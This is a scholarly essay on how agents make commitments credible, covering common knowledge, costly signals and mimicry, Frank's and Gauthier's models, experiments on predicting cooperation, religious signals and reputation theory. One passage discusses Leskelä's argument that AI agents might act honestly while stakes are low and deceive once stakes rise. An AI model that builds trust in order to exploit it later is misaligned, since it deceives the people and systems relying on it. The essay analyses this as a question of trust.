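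Daniel Greco replies that if this is right, we must give up explanations in economics and linguistics that rely on common knowledge, which he considers too great a loss. Lederman answers that a simplified model can reveal the structure of a situation without being literally true. This answer seems better here, because the models of lending and deterrence in this literature are useful even though no lender calculates with exact probabilities.

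Thomason (2021), in *Common Knowledge, Common Attitudes, and Social Reasoning*, defends a weaker form of common belief. He thinks people take certain things for granted when making a particular decision, and assume by default that others do too, unless something seems abnormal. They do not have to check each level, just as someone can know that every prime is followed by a larger one without examining the primes one by one. What they take for granted also depends on the stakes. Thomason normally believes that his accountant has received his email, but if a missed deadline would mean a large fine, he loses that belief and asks for an acknowledgement. This would explain why people rely on one another's honesty in everyday dealings but demand proof before a large loan. The two generals have a great deal at stake, so Thomason's defaults may not hold in cases like theirs, where the levels matter.

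Other defenders define common knowledge differently. Williams (2023), in *Publicity and Common Commitment to Believe*, argues that if information is public in a group, its members are jointly committed to believing it, at every level. People can be committed to believing things they have never thought about, so this requires less of them than an infinite series of actual beliefs would. Nagel rejects the hierarchy. She holds that two people have common knowledge when conversation or eye contact unites them in a single state of knowing, which would explain why a telephone call helps the prisoners and more footage does not. If she is right, agents who want others to rely on their values should talk to them directly instead of leaving evidence for each to find alone.

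Commitments can be credible however this dispute is resolved, because people can have common p-belief even when their judgement is imprecise. Suppose two people each estimate the height of a pole with an error of up to 1 cm, having no prior idea of its height, and both estimates are at least 300 cm. Each thinks there is at least an even chance that the other's estimate is also 300 cm or more, and anyone with such an estimate is certain that the pole is at least 299 cm tall. They therefore have common 1/2-belief, but not common knowledge, that the pole is at least 299 cm tall. Ruth and Sam need only common 1/3-belief, so they could cooperate if they had evidence this good about each other's values. It would not be enough for Nagel's prisoners, who need something much closer to certainty.

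## Signals of a value and the problem of imitators

Ruth and Sam can cooperate if each has good enough evidence of the other's values, and A will lend to B if A thinks repayment is likely enough. But nobody can observe a value directly, so counterparties have to rely on signs, such as what people say, how they look when they say it, or how strictly they keep the rules of their religion. An imitator, who lacks the value, may show the same signs to win the same trust.

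### What a sign has to cost

A borrower who says "I am honest" tells A very little. The loan is worth 10 to a borrower with a conscience and 25 to one without, so if saying the words were enough to get it, both would say them and A couldn't tell them apart. Schelling's cult has the same weakness. Once outsiders can pass for members, they too will say "cross my heart", and sellers will stop trusting the words.

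In *Trust in Signs* (2001), Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta distinguish the hidden properties that make someone trustworthy (krypta) from the visible signs of those properties (manifesta). Anyone who relies on signs has to decide whether to trust them. A taxi driver who stops for a passenger at night can see his clothes and luggage but not whether he plans to rob her, and a robber who knows what reassures drivers can dress accordingly.

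A sign separates people with the property from imitators if only those with the property find it worth showing. Charging everyone the same amount would not achieve this in the loan example. If A asked all applicants to burn 12 units of their own money first, honest borrowers would withdraw, because the loan brings them only 10, while an imitator would still gain 13. To separate them, the sign must cost an honest borrower less than 10 and an imitator more than 25. Eric Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Signalling* states the general rule that signals are useful only if their costs differ between types.

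Imitators are easier to screen out with threats than with promises. In the deterrence example, a defender with honour loses 15 when the challenger attacks, because it retaliates, while a defender without honour loses 10, so the defender with honour gains more from peace. An ordeal in which everyone lost 12 would separate them, since only defenders with honour would go through it, although it would leave them just 3 better off than an attack. With a loan, an imitator gains more from being thought honest than an honest borrower does.

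Honest people can send reliable signals without giving anything up. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) constructs versions of two standard models of animal signalling in which signals are honest and the sender gives up nothing, even though the animals' interests conflict. Signals can stay honest because a dishonest one would leave the sender worse off. For example, if the law punishes false statements about income, a truthful applicant can sign an income declaration without losing anything.

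A sign can be useful even when some imitators can fake it. Suppose half of all borrowers are honest and all honest borrowers show the sign, while a share m of the imitators can easily fake it. A borrower with the sign is then honest with probability 1/(1 + m), which is above A's threshold of 2/3 if m is below 1/2. If only a fifth of borrowers are honest, m has to be below 1/8.

Statements become more informative if people dislike lying. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds this dislike to a standard model of communication, which turns statements into costly signals. The dislike of lying helps A less than one might hope, because a borrower with no qualms about keeping the money probably has few about lying. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, studied markets in which sellers know more than buyers about their goods. They found that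 honest sellers alone do not make trade more likely.
That also requires a condition they call traceability, which prevents arbitrage, presumably because bad goods could otherwise reach buyers through honest sellers. However, if both the quality of goods and people's dislike of misrepresentation vary continuously, the market cannot break down completely.

The same reasoning applies to organisations. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, considers how companies that develop AI might show that their work benefits society. They publish ethical principles, report scores on fairness tests and agree to independent audits. Rosenstock argues that an explicit commitment to behave ethically signals ethical intent only if the companies that make such commitments do in fact behave better. A company can easily issue a statement of principles without changing anything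 else, whereas an audit could reveal its failures.

### Frank's blusher

Robert Frank's theory that emotions bind people depends on signs that imitators find hard to copy. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) observed that a blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but people who need others' trust can benefit greatly if others know that they blush.

Suppose A thinks B is honest with probability 0.6, and knows that B blushes three times out of four when lying and never otherwise. If B promises to repay without blushing, A's probability that B is honest rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86, which is high enough for A to lend. If B never blushed, A would learn nothing from B's face and would refuse. An honest person who would blush when lying is therefore better off than an honest person who wouldn't, provided A knows about the blushing.

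Few signs are this clear. In Frank's model, everyone gives off a signal of honesty, which is stronger on average in honest people, but some dishonest people still look more honest than some honest ones. People choose partners by their signals and deal with each partner once. According to Wang and Wu, the model shows that evolution favors people who can both commit themselves and identify others who have done so.

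Frank also allowed for the effort of judging someone's character. Suppose two cooperators who go into business together earn 4 each and two defectors earn 2 each, while a defector who cheats a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A cooperator who spends 1 unit on scrutiny is sure to find another cooperator, and so earns 3. If a share h of the population cooperates, a cooperator who takes the first partner available earns 4h on average. Scrutiny is therefore worthwhile only if h is below 3/4.

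When fewer than three quarters of people cooperate, cooperators check their partners and earn 3, while defectors are left to deal with one another and earn 2, so cooperators become more common. When more than three quarters cooperate, nobody checks. If 80% cooperate, for example, cooperators earn 3.2 and defectors earn 5.2, so defectors become more common. The population settles at about one defector in four. Cooperators are then common enough that people are tempted not to check their partners, and defectors profit from those who don't.

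If scrutiny costs C, the share of defectors settles at C/4. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Living Economics' summary of Frank's argument, concludes more generally that a society will have more defectors if character is harder to detect. If scrutiny costs more than 2, cooperators who check their partners earn less than defectors earn from one another, and cooperation disappears. A value can therefore fail to support commitments if detecting it takes too much effort, even when counterparties have a reliable way to do so.

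### Gauthier's condition for partly readable people

David Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates only with people it expects to cooperate too, so it has to judge their character. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent rather than transparent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but still make mistakes.

*Morals by Agreement* derives how well people must read one another for constrained maximization to be advantageous. Someone who exploits a partner gets 1 and the victim gets 0. Each gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if neither does. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability r. A straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one exploits them with probability e. In all other cases, neither cooperates.

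- Half of a constrained maximizer's meetings are with its own kind, and in a share r of these it gains an extra 1/3. The other half are with straightforward maximizers, and in a share e of these it loses 1/3. Its expected payoff is 1/3 + r/6 - e/6.
- Half of a straightforward maximizer's meetings are with constrained maximizers, and in a share e of these it gains an extra 2/3. Its expected payoff is 1/3 + e/3.

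The constrained maximizer does better if r/6 - e/6 is greater than e/3, which means that r must be more than three times e.

If constrained maximizers make up a share c of the population, the ratio r/e must exceed 1 + 1/c. This threshold is 6 if a fifth of people are constrained and about 2.1 if nine tenths are. It never falls below 2, because even when almost everyone cooperates, exploiting someone brings twice as much as cooperating does. Gauthier inferred that constrained maximizers have good reason to improve their judgement of other people.

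The condition can also be stated in terms of accuracy. Suppose everyone judges everyone else correctly with probability a. Two constrained maximizers recognise each other with probability a². Gauthier counted a constrained maximizer as exploited when it misjudges a straightforward maximizer who judges it correctly, which has probability a(1 - a). The ratio of the first probability to the second is a/(1 - a), which is greater than 3 if a is above 3/4.

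### Imitators can improve too

Frank and Gauthier took the quality of the signs as given. In a 2011 survey, the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson objected that signals of emotion, and their connection to those emotions, are products of evolution. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, quote their warning that "we cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible." Some harmless animals look like dangerous ones, and people often mislead others about their feelings and intentions.

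Biologists make a similar objection to greenbeards. In this thought experiment, a gene gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. A mutant with the beard but not the helpfulness would receive help without giving any, so it would spread. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) notes that a signal of cooperation needs to be more than difficult for defectors to produce, since any mutation that made it easy for them would spread. An arms race between deceivers and sceptical observers might instead lead to a population in which cooperation is frequent and exploitation is rare.

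Heller and Mohlin built a model in which people's preferences and their skill at deception evolve together. Greater skill takes more resources, either energy for a larger brain or time that could have been spent learning something else. When two people meet, the more skilled one sometimes deceives the other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If there is no deception, each sees the other's preferences.

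Whether cooperation is stable depends on the deviation gain and the effective cost of deception. The deviation gain is how much someone gains by not cooperating when everyone else does. In the game that Ruth and Sam play, it is 5 - 3 = 2. The effective cost of deception is the smallest ratio, across skill levels, of the cost of a level to the probability that someone at that level can deceive an unskilled person. Heller and Mohlin prove that a population in which everyone plays the same action is stable only if that action is efficient and its deviation gain is no greater than the effective cost of deception. In games where players can punish one another, these conditions are also sufficient.

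The proof starts with people who have no skill at deception, cooperate with one another, and punish anyone they can tell will not cooperate. Newcomers with equally little skill cannot profit from defecting, because the others see through them. Suppose a newcomer acquires a skill that works with probability s but lowers their payoff by k. Before subtracting k, they get 5 when the deception works and at most 3 otherwise, so their average payoff is at most 3 + 2s - k. This is no better than 3 if k/s is at least 2. For example, if k is 0.5, deceivers cannot spread when the skill works one time in five (k/s = 2.5), but they can when it works one time in three (k/s = 1.5).

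No one in a stable population of this kind has any skill at deception, because having the skill lowers an agent's payoff and there is nobody worth deceiving. Heller and Mohlin also show that in games where no two outcomes have the same payoffs, every stable population behaves efficiently. So if skill at deception lowers payoffs too little in such a game, the population has no stable state, not even universal defection.

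This answers the mimicry objection only in part. The model explains why people might not become good at hiding their preferences, but it assumes that people who cannot hide them reveal them completely. Heller and Mohlin stress how much depends on what people can see when nobody is deceiving them, and Robson and Samuelson wanted an explanation of why an honest face reveals anything at all. Still, the model improves on the idea that cooperation needs a sign no one can fake, because it allows for fakes as long as faking is difficult enough relative to what the faker gains. Cooperation is then more secure when the temptation is small, and people would need better signs before trusting someone with a large sum.

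### Judging strangers in the laboratory

Psychologists and economists have studied whether people can in fact tell who will cooperate by asking strangers to predict one another's behaviour. *The evolution of one-shot cooperation* (1993), by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, reports the best-known experiment. Ninety-nine people talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They could make promises but had no way to enforce them. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player also predicted what the other two would do, which produced 198 predictions.

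About 74% of the decisions were cooperative. When players expected someone to cooperate, they were right 81% of the time. When they expected someone to defect, they were right 57% of the time, more than twice what guessing would have achieved. These figures imply that they recognised about 89% of the cooperators but mistook about 60% of the defectors for cooperators.

The payoffs, divided by three, match those in Gauthier's example, so his condition gives a rough idea of whether people's predictions were accurate enough for cooperators to do better than defectors. Two cooperators would recognise each other about 79% of the time, and a defector who could recognise cooperators would exploit one about 53% of the time. The ratio of these rates is about 1.5, but with 74% of the population cooperating, it would have to be above 2.35. Defectors would therefore have done better if people had acted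 on their predictions. The comparison is loose, because someone who defects in one game may be a conditional cooperator who mistrusted that particular partner.

Other researchers have repeated the experiment with mixed results. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three further studies, with 60, 84 and 158 participants. People predicted better than chance in the second and third studies but not in the first, which had the largest groups. When the researchers combined these studies with the original experiment and two earlier replications, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for a partner who cooperated as for one who defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). The results differed a lot between studies, so the average is only a rough guide.

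An odds ratio of 2.19 is not much help to a lender. If people take 80% of cooperators for cooperators, this ratio means they also take about 65% of defectors for cooperators. Suppose A thinks B will repay with probability 0.6 and then gets a good impression from a conversation. At this accuracy, the probability rises to 0.65, still below the 2/3 threshold for lending. A would lend only if the probability had already been close to the threshold. The result also falls short of Gauthier's condition for a population in which half are constrained. That condition requires r/e to be above 3, but r/e can't be greater than the odds ratio.

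Sparks and colleagues left out the few people who had said openly that they would defect. Their partners always believed them, correctly. Nobody would gain by falsely claiming to be a defector, so even a statement that is easy to make can be credible when it counts against the speaker.

People may judge someone much less accurately if they do not know beforehand that they will need to. Manson and colleagues had 105 students talk for ten minutes in groups of three and only then told them about a prisoner's dilemma. Each could keep $3 or transfer it to a partner, who would receive double. The players guessed 109 of 206 decisions correctly, when chance would have given 108. Other people who watched the conversations on video did not do significantly better than chance either, although those who had not been told about the game showed a slight tendency to.

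The players seem to have based their predictions on their own choices rather than on their partners. In 87% of cases, they expected a partner to do what they had just done to that partner. After controlling for this, they were more likely to expect cooperation from people who scored higher on a scale of callousness and manipulativeness, as would happen if such people are good at imitating trustworthy ones.

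Unlike players in the other design, players who know about the game can ask each other what they intend to do. Manson and colleagues point out that this changes the task from detecting defectors to detecting lies, which may be easier. A lender can also ask, so the experiments with announced games are probably the better comparison for a case like the loan.

In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven showed people recordings of a game show that ended with contestants playing a prisoner's dilemma for large cash prizes. Observers estimated how likely each contestant was to cooperate, before and after the contestants talked. Their estimates were on average only 7 percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who did not. They correctly expected cooperation more often from women and from contestants who had volunteered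 a promise. A voluntary promise seems to carry some information, even though there is no penalty for making one.

Outside observers also tend to underestimate how often people cooperate. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* (2024), raters saw labels, photographs or short videos of 94 players and judged each within a few seconds. They expected 58.7% to cooperate in the first round, and 74.5% did. The video viewers in Manson and colleagues' study also expected too little cooperation, but people who had met their partners in Sparks and colleagues' studies expected too much. Meeting someone may make people more trusting without making them much better at predicting whether that person will cooperate.

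People also respond to signs that turn out to mean little. Manson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by David DeSteno and others, in which people who often crossed their arms, leaned back, or touched their hands and face gave less to their partners in a similar game. When a robot made the same gestures, people expected it to be less generous. But in Manson and colleagues' own study, these gestures predicted neither what people did nor what others expected of them.

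### Moral judgements as signs

People's moral opinions may be a better guide to their values than their gestures. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (2016), Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett asked people about others who had given an opinion on a moral dilemma, such as whether to push one man in front of a runaway trolley to save five. In five studies, people preferred partners who followed a rule against killing to partners who would kill one person to save more. They rated the rule followers as more moral and more trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in economic games.

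This makes sense if the judgement reflects how someone would treat a promise, since a borrower who weighs the consequences each time may find a better use for the money than repaying it.

The studies show that people treat rule-based judgements as a sign of trustworthiness, but not that the sign is accurate. *The costs of being consequentialist* (2018) uses a prisoner's dilemma to test both whether people expect those who judge by consequences to cooperate less and whether those who judge this way do cooperate less. If people expect a difference that does not exist, imitators have an easy way to win trust. Anyone can claim that they would not push the man, and hardly anyone will have to prove it. The judgement is more informative if people give it without knowing that it will affect whether others trust them.

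### Costly religious requirements

Religious groups often make heavy demands of their members, such as forbidding ordinary food or clothing or requiring long hours of prayer. Laurence Iannaccone's *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) explains why such demands could benefit the group. Every member gains from the others' contributions, so even people who would contribute little have a reason to join. Strict requirements keep out people who are not committed enough to put up with them. They also make life outside the group less attractive, for example by making it awkward to eat or socialise with outsiders, so those who stay devote more time to the group.

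Strict requirements separate believers from imitators only if they are harder on imitators. They plausibly are, because someone who thinks that God hears her prayers gets something from an hour of prayer that an unbeliever does not. If keeping the rules is worth -5 to a believer and -30 to an unbeliever, and a loan from a fellow member is worth 20, only the believer will keep the rules to get the loan. Such rules therefore differ from A's request that every applicant burn money, which is no harder on imitators than on believers.

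Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested the idea with historical data in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003). They collected records of what 83 nineteenth-century American communes demanded of their members. Religious communes demanded more than secular ones and lasted longer. Among the religious communes, those that demanded more also tended to survive longer, but this pattern did not hold among the secular ones.

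The contrast fits the signalling theory, since a secular rule has no special appeal to committed members and so may be no easier for them to follow than for anyone else. But the communes chose their own rules, and those that survived for other reasons may have had more time to develop demanding ones. Iannaccone's other mechanism would also make strict communes survive longer. If members stay because they have cut their ties with outsiders and lack alternatives, following the rules need not be evidence of their values.

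Such signs can also work on people outside the religion. In *Costly Signaling Increases Trust, Even Across Religious Affiliations* (2015), Deborah Hall and colleagues found that Christians in the United States had more trust in people who made sacrifices for their religion, such as following its dietary rules, even if those people were Muslims. The Christians did not share the Muslims' religious beliefs, so they may have taken the sacrifice as a sign of a more general quality, such as self-discipline.

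A burdensome sign can therefore be reliable and still not indicate the value the counterparty cares about. Druzin (2011) discusses the legal scholar Eric Posner's theory that people follow social norms, from wearing a tie on a hot day to keeping a green lawn, to show that they care about the future. The burden makes the norm a signal, since an impatient person would not bear it for the sake of later cooperation. But a patient person may be entirely selfish. If B repays only in the hope of more loans, B will keep the last one, which a conscientious borrower would repay. A sign of patience is therefore not enough for a lender who will deal with B only once.

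### Signs that one person sees and signs that everyone sees

A private sign, such as a blush that only A notices, is enough if A lends alone. If the decision also depends on other counterparties, it matters whether they saw the sign and whether A knows that they did.

Suppose B needs money from two lenders, A and C. Anyone who lends gains 5 if the other also lends and B repays, and otherwise loses 10. As before, each needs a probability of success above 2/3. Half of all borrowers are honest, and a sign of B's character is correct 75% of the time. If A and C see the same good sign together, each thinks B is honest with probability 0.75 and knows that the other thinks so too, so both can lend.

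Suppose instead that A and C each privately see a separate sign, with the same accuracy, and cannot tell each other about it. If A's sign is good, B is honest with probability 0.75. But C will lend only if C's own sign is also good, which happens 75% of the time when B is honest. The probability that B is honest and C lends is therefore 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, so A refuses, and C refuses for the same reason. Private signs would have to be about 82% accurate for the loan to go ahead.

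A and C could do even better by telling each other what they have seen. If both signs are good, the probability that B is honest is 0.9, because they now have two pieces of evidence instead of the one the public sign gave them. Private evidence about someone's values is therefore useful, but people may have to share it before they can act on it together.

Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies create common knowledge. People at a ceremony see what happens and also see one another watching. When someone makes a vow before a congregation, each member learns about the speaker and knows that the others have heard the vow too. Distinctive clothing has a similar effect every day. Public religious requirements therefore have an advantage over private devotion, which may be just as sincere but leaves each observer unsure what the others know.

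A public signal creates common knowledge of the signal, and whether it also creates common knowledge of the value depends on how people interpret it. Rosenstock points out that the same signal may mean different things to an AI company's workers, competitors, customers and regulators. If a company publishes a set of ethical principles, its customers may take them as evidence of good intentions while its competitors dismiss them as advertising. Everyone then knows that the company has published the principles, and knows that the others know, but they have no shared view of what the company will do.

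## Track records and origins as evidence of values

A lender who learns little from a borrower's face can still ask whether the borrower repaid earlier loans, and so learn what the borrower did when there was money to gain by cheating. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) defines a player's reputation as the beliefs that others hold about its unknown characteristics and use to predict what it will do. Reputation in this sense requires uncertainty, because people who already know an agent's characteristics have nothing to learn about them from its past.

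### When past conduct tells nothing

Suppose a defender will face twenty challengers, one after another, and each can see how the defender treated the earlier ones. As before, the defender loses 10 if attacked and another 5 if it retaliates, and a challenger attacks if it thinks the probability of retaliation is below 1/2. Even a defender without honour seems to have a reason to retaliate early on, since losing 5 now might prevent many later losses of 10.

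But suppose it is common knowledge that the defender has no honour. It will not retaliate against the twentieth and last challenger, because there is no later challenger to deter. Retaliating against the nineteenth would therefore not deter the twentieth, so the defender has no reason to do that either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. The economist Reinhard Selten published this argument in 1978 as the chain-store paradox, with a chain of shops as the defender and local competitors as the challengers. The result is odd because a challenger who had watched the defender retaliate ten times in a row would still have to predict that it wouldn't retaliate again.

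Milgrom and Roberts trace the paradox to common knowledge of the firm's best response. Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a slight chance that the firm is predisposed to fight is enough to remove the paradox. They also report a case, pointed out by Milgrom, that requires even less doubt. If every challenger knows that the defender has no honour but is unsure whether the others know, the defender may retaliate against one challenger to impress the others. A challenger who foresees this will stay away. A defender can therefore deter attacks even when every challenger knows it has no honour, as long as this is not common knowledge.

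### At most six attacks

Now suppose challengers think there is a 1% chance that the defender has a sense of honour so strong that it always retaliates. Call this probability μ, and let r be the overall probability, in a challenger's view, that the defender will retaliate, whether or not it has this sense of honour. If the defender retaliates, Bayes' rule raises the probability of honour from μ to μ/r. A challenger attacks only if r is at most 1/2, so μ at least doubles each time the defender retaliates against an attack.

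After one such attack, the probability of honour is at least 2%. This minimum doubles with each further one, reaching 64% after the sixth. Retaliation is then at least 64% likely whatever a defender without honour would do, so nobody attacks again. A defender that always retaliates therefore faces at most six attacks, even with thousands of challengers.

*Lecture 9* of a game theory course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general limit on the number of attacks as log μ / log q, where μ is the initial probability and q is the highest probability of retaliation at which a challenger would still attack. If the initial probability is one in a thousand, the limit is nine attacks. If it is zero, there is no limit, because any multiple of zero is zero.

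The defender loses 90 in total if it retaliates six times. If it never retaliates and the challengers know this, it loses 10 to each of them. A defender without honour therefore does better to act as if it had honour when it expects at least ten challengers.

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proved a general result of this kind. One player meets a series of opponents who each play once and have seen all the earlier play. If the opponents give any positive probability to a type that always plays the strategy the player would most like to commit to, then a patient enough player gets almost as much in every equilibrium as it would by openly committing. In the deterrence example, suppose the defender values each later encounter at d times the one before. By always retaliating, it can keep its average loss per encounter to at most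 15(1 - d⁶), which is about 7.0 if d = 0.9 and 0.9 if d = 0.99.

This result requires very little shared knowledge about how everyone will reason. According to Wolitzky, it is enough that the opponents respond optimally to some strategy that a selfish long-run player could have, and that this strategy is optimal against what they do. That takes only two rounds of reasoning about one another.

However, a good record may persuade challengers that the defender will retaliate without persuading them that it has honour. Retaliation is evidence of honour only when some defenders would not have retaliated. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the first fourteen of the twenty challengers do not attack, because they expect the defender to retaliate whether or not it has honour, and they learn nothing about its honour by staying away. The last six have some reason to attack, since a defender without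 honour has less to protect as the end approaches.

The bound also assumes that only the defender's type is in doubt. Kreps and Wilson considered a challenger who might be the type that always attacks. Each side then has a reputation to protect, and both may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give in first.

### A borrower whom nobody trusts

A borrower cannot make anyone test its honesty by lending to it. Suppose each lender in a series thinks that borrower B is honest with probability 0.6, expects dishonest borrowers to keep the money, and will lend only if the probability of honesty is at least 2/3. The first lender refuses. The second has seen no loan or repayment, so her estimate is also 0.6 and she refuses, as does every later lender for the same reason. Nobody makes the first loan, even though a single repayment would prove B's honesty, because on these assumptions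 only honest borrowers repay.

Threats are easier to prove than promises because challengers who doubt a defender attack it, which gives the defender a chance to prove them wrong. Lenders who doubt a borrower don't lend, so the borrower has no chance to show them that it would repay.

Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modification when players do not move simultaneously, because others may be unable to tell two of the long-run player's strategies apart. For example, as long as nobody lends, a borrower who would repay looks the same as one who wouldn't. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) makes the same point about games in which the short-run players can decline to take part, since declining hides from later players what the long-run player would have done.

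The lenders might avoid this problem by thinking further ahead. If a dishonest B expects a second lender to hear about the first loan, it can get 25 by keeping the first loan without repaying, or 10 + 25 = 35 by repaying the first and defaulting on the second. The first lender can then lend safely even though she distrusts B, as long as she is confident that B plans ahead and that the next lender will learn of the repayment and find it persuasive.

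Taking part may not be enough if observers can misread good conduct. Ely and colleagues start from Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki's example of a mechanic who alone can tell whether a car needs a tune-up or a new engine. A dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine, so an honest one who has to replace several worn-out engines in a row looks dishonest. Eventually one more replacement would drive his customers away, and he is tempted to give a tune-up to a car that needs an engine. Motorists foresee this and stop coming one replacement sooner, so the temptation also arises sooner, and so on. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 10* that a very patient honest mechanic ends up with hardly any business, even if dishonest mechanics are rare.

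Ely and colleagues show that the problem remains when motorists also learn whether past repairs worked, unless this information is perfectly accurate. The problem goes away if enough mechanics would make the right repair regardless of how it looked to motorists. Such mechanics have a value that doesn't depend on their reputation, whereas the honest mechanic in the example will make the wrong repair to look good.

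### Small loans before large ones

Lenders often give strangers small loans first. If every amount in the loan example is a tenth as large, the threshold is still 2/3, because the possible loss and gain shrink together. But a lender who will meet B again might accept an expected loss of 0.2 on the small loan to find out whether B is honest.

This works only if dishonest borrowers keep the small loan. B gets 2.5 by keeping it, but by repaying it B gets 1 and perhaps a full loan, which is worth 25 if B keeps it. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses this problem for an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy may give accurate advice on minor matters to build trust, then deceive when enough is at stake.

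In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä applies a similar argument to AI systems that deal with one another over a very long time. If the stakes keep rising, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later. Agents competing to expand may also expect fewer future dealings as the stakes rise, because one of them could eliminate the others. Leskelä concludes that repeated dealings alone give limited information about whom to trust.

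A commenter on the post replied that this account must be incomplete. If honesty at low stakes is weak evidence of honesty at high stakes, fewer dishonest agents will bother to be honest when stakes are low, which makes low-stakes honesty stronger evidence. The process continues until it reaches an equilibrium.

The loan example has such an equilibrium, in which three quarters of dishonest borrowers repay the small loan. If all of them repaid it, repayment would leave the probability of honesty at 0.6, the lender would refuse the full loan, and dishonest borrowers would have no reason to repay the small one. If none of them repaid it, repayment would prove honesty, and all of them would want to repay. When three quarters repay, a borrower who has repaid is honest with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3) = 2/3, and the lender is indifferent about making the full loan. She makes it with a probability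 g that leaves dishonest borrowers indifferent about repaying the small loan, so 1 + 25g = 2.5 and g = 0.06.

The commenter is therefore right that honesty at low stakes is still some evidence, but it is weak evidence when the stakes rise as steeply as they do here. An honest borrower who repays the small first loan gets the full loan only 6% of the time. This would rise to 30% if the first loan were half the size of the full loan, and to 60% if they were the same size.

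The commenter also suggested that agents could use their early dealings to steer towards a future in which important outcomes depend on many small interactions instead of a few large ones. This would help if they could divide a large loan into instalments, for example, but an agent cannot surrender in a war a little at a time and keep the option of changing its mind. The calculation also leaves out an advantage that people may have and a very different kind of mind might lack. The commenter noted that people find it psychologically difficult to switch between honesty and lying, so someone's habits in small matters may carry over to large ones.

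### Reputations that fade

The cases so far assume that everyone sees exactly what the agent did, but lenders may see only that B missed a payment, not whether B cheated or was unlucky. Wolitzky describes a theorem by Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson (2004) about such cases. If any conduct can produce any observed outcome, but different conduct produces the outcomes with different frequencies, an agent that only imitates a value will eventually lose its reputation for it. The theorem applies to values that require the agent to pass up a gain.

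An agent with an excellent reputation loses little of it by cheating once. Suppose lenders think B is honest with probability 0.999, and honest borrowers miss 5% of payments through bad luck. Even if a dishonest borrower would certainly have missed this payment, missing it lowers the probability that B is honest only to about 0.98. A dishonest B can therefore cheat from time to time, but the missed payments eventually add up as evidence of its dishonesty.

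The theorem concerns agents that lack the value, and it implies that a long enough record will expose them. An honest borrower's missed payments stay near 5%, so its reputation lasts. But exposure can take a very long time, and Fudenberg and Levine's result, which they later extended to noisy observations, implies that a patient imitator can do well in the meantime.

Agents who only imitate good values can have reason to behave well for longer if others keep having new reasons to doubt them. Wolitzky discusses a model by Mailath and Samuelson of a firm whose customers see the quality of its products but not its effort. If the firm's character never changes, it can slack off once its reputation is nearly perfect without customers realizing it. Customers foresee this, and in the simplest equilibria the firm never makes an effort. If there is always some chance that an incompetent owner has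 taken over, customers never become so sure of the firm, and it can have a lasting reason to work hard.

Short memories also let selfish agents regain trust and exploit it. In a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2014), counterparties see only an agent's recent conduct and trust the agent more as its last offence recedes. A selfish agent waits until they can no longer see the offence and then cheats again, so a counterparty who sees a clean recent record may be about to be cheated.

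An agent's conduct can also reveal facts other than its values. *Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values* (Pei, 2018) considers a firm that knows more than its potential competitors about demand in its market. If the firm fights a competitor that enters, the competitor loses 1 in one state of the market but gains 1 in the other. If competitors take fighting as a sign of the second state, the firm's fighting may convince them that it will always fight, yet also encourage them to enter. Similarly, a defender that retaliates fiercely may reveal that it has something worth taking.

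### Origins

Part of an agent's history predates any track record it might want to protect. Leskelä suggests that a choice to stick to commitments might have "verifiable origins" in the agent's past. These could include an upbringing, a process that selected the agent for some quality, an ancestry it shares with others, or the training of an AI system.

Origins are most useful when there is no record. If nine out of ten people from B's community repay their debts, a lender who knows this can start from a probability of 90% instead of 60% and make the first loan. In the deterrence example, if a defender's origins raise the initial probability of honour from 1% to 10%, the maximum number of attacks falls from six to three.

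The argument works only if the history reliably produces the value, which is hard to establish. The Quakers, a religious movement that began in seventeenth-century England, are a promising case. Their founder, George Fox, wrote in his journal that Quaker tradesmen at first lost customers because of their unusual manners, but that customers came back when they found that Quakers kept their word and treated a child sent to the shop as fairly as an adult. People had learned from dealing with some Quakers what to expect from the rest, so a young Quaker with no record of his own could benefit from the record of other Quakers.

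It is less clear that a Quaker upbringing produced honesty as a value. Quaker congregations could expel members who failed to pay their debts, so a selfish member also had a reason to pay. For an ordinary loan, the borrower's motive doesn't matter to the lender, who only wants the money back. It would matter if the borrower were about to leave the community or could cheat without anyone finding out.

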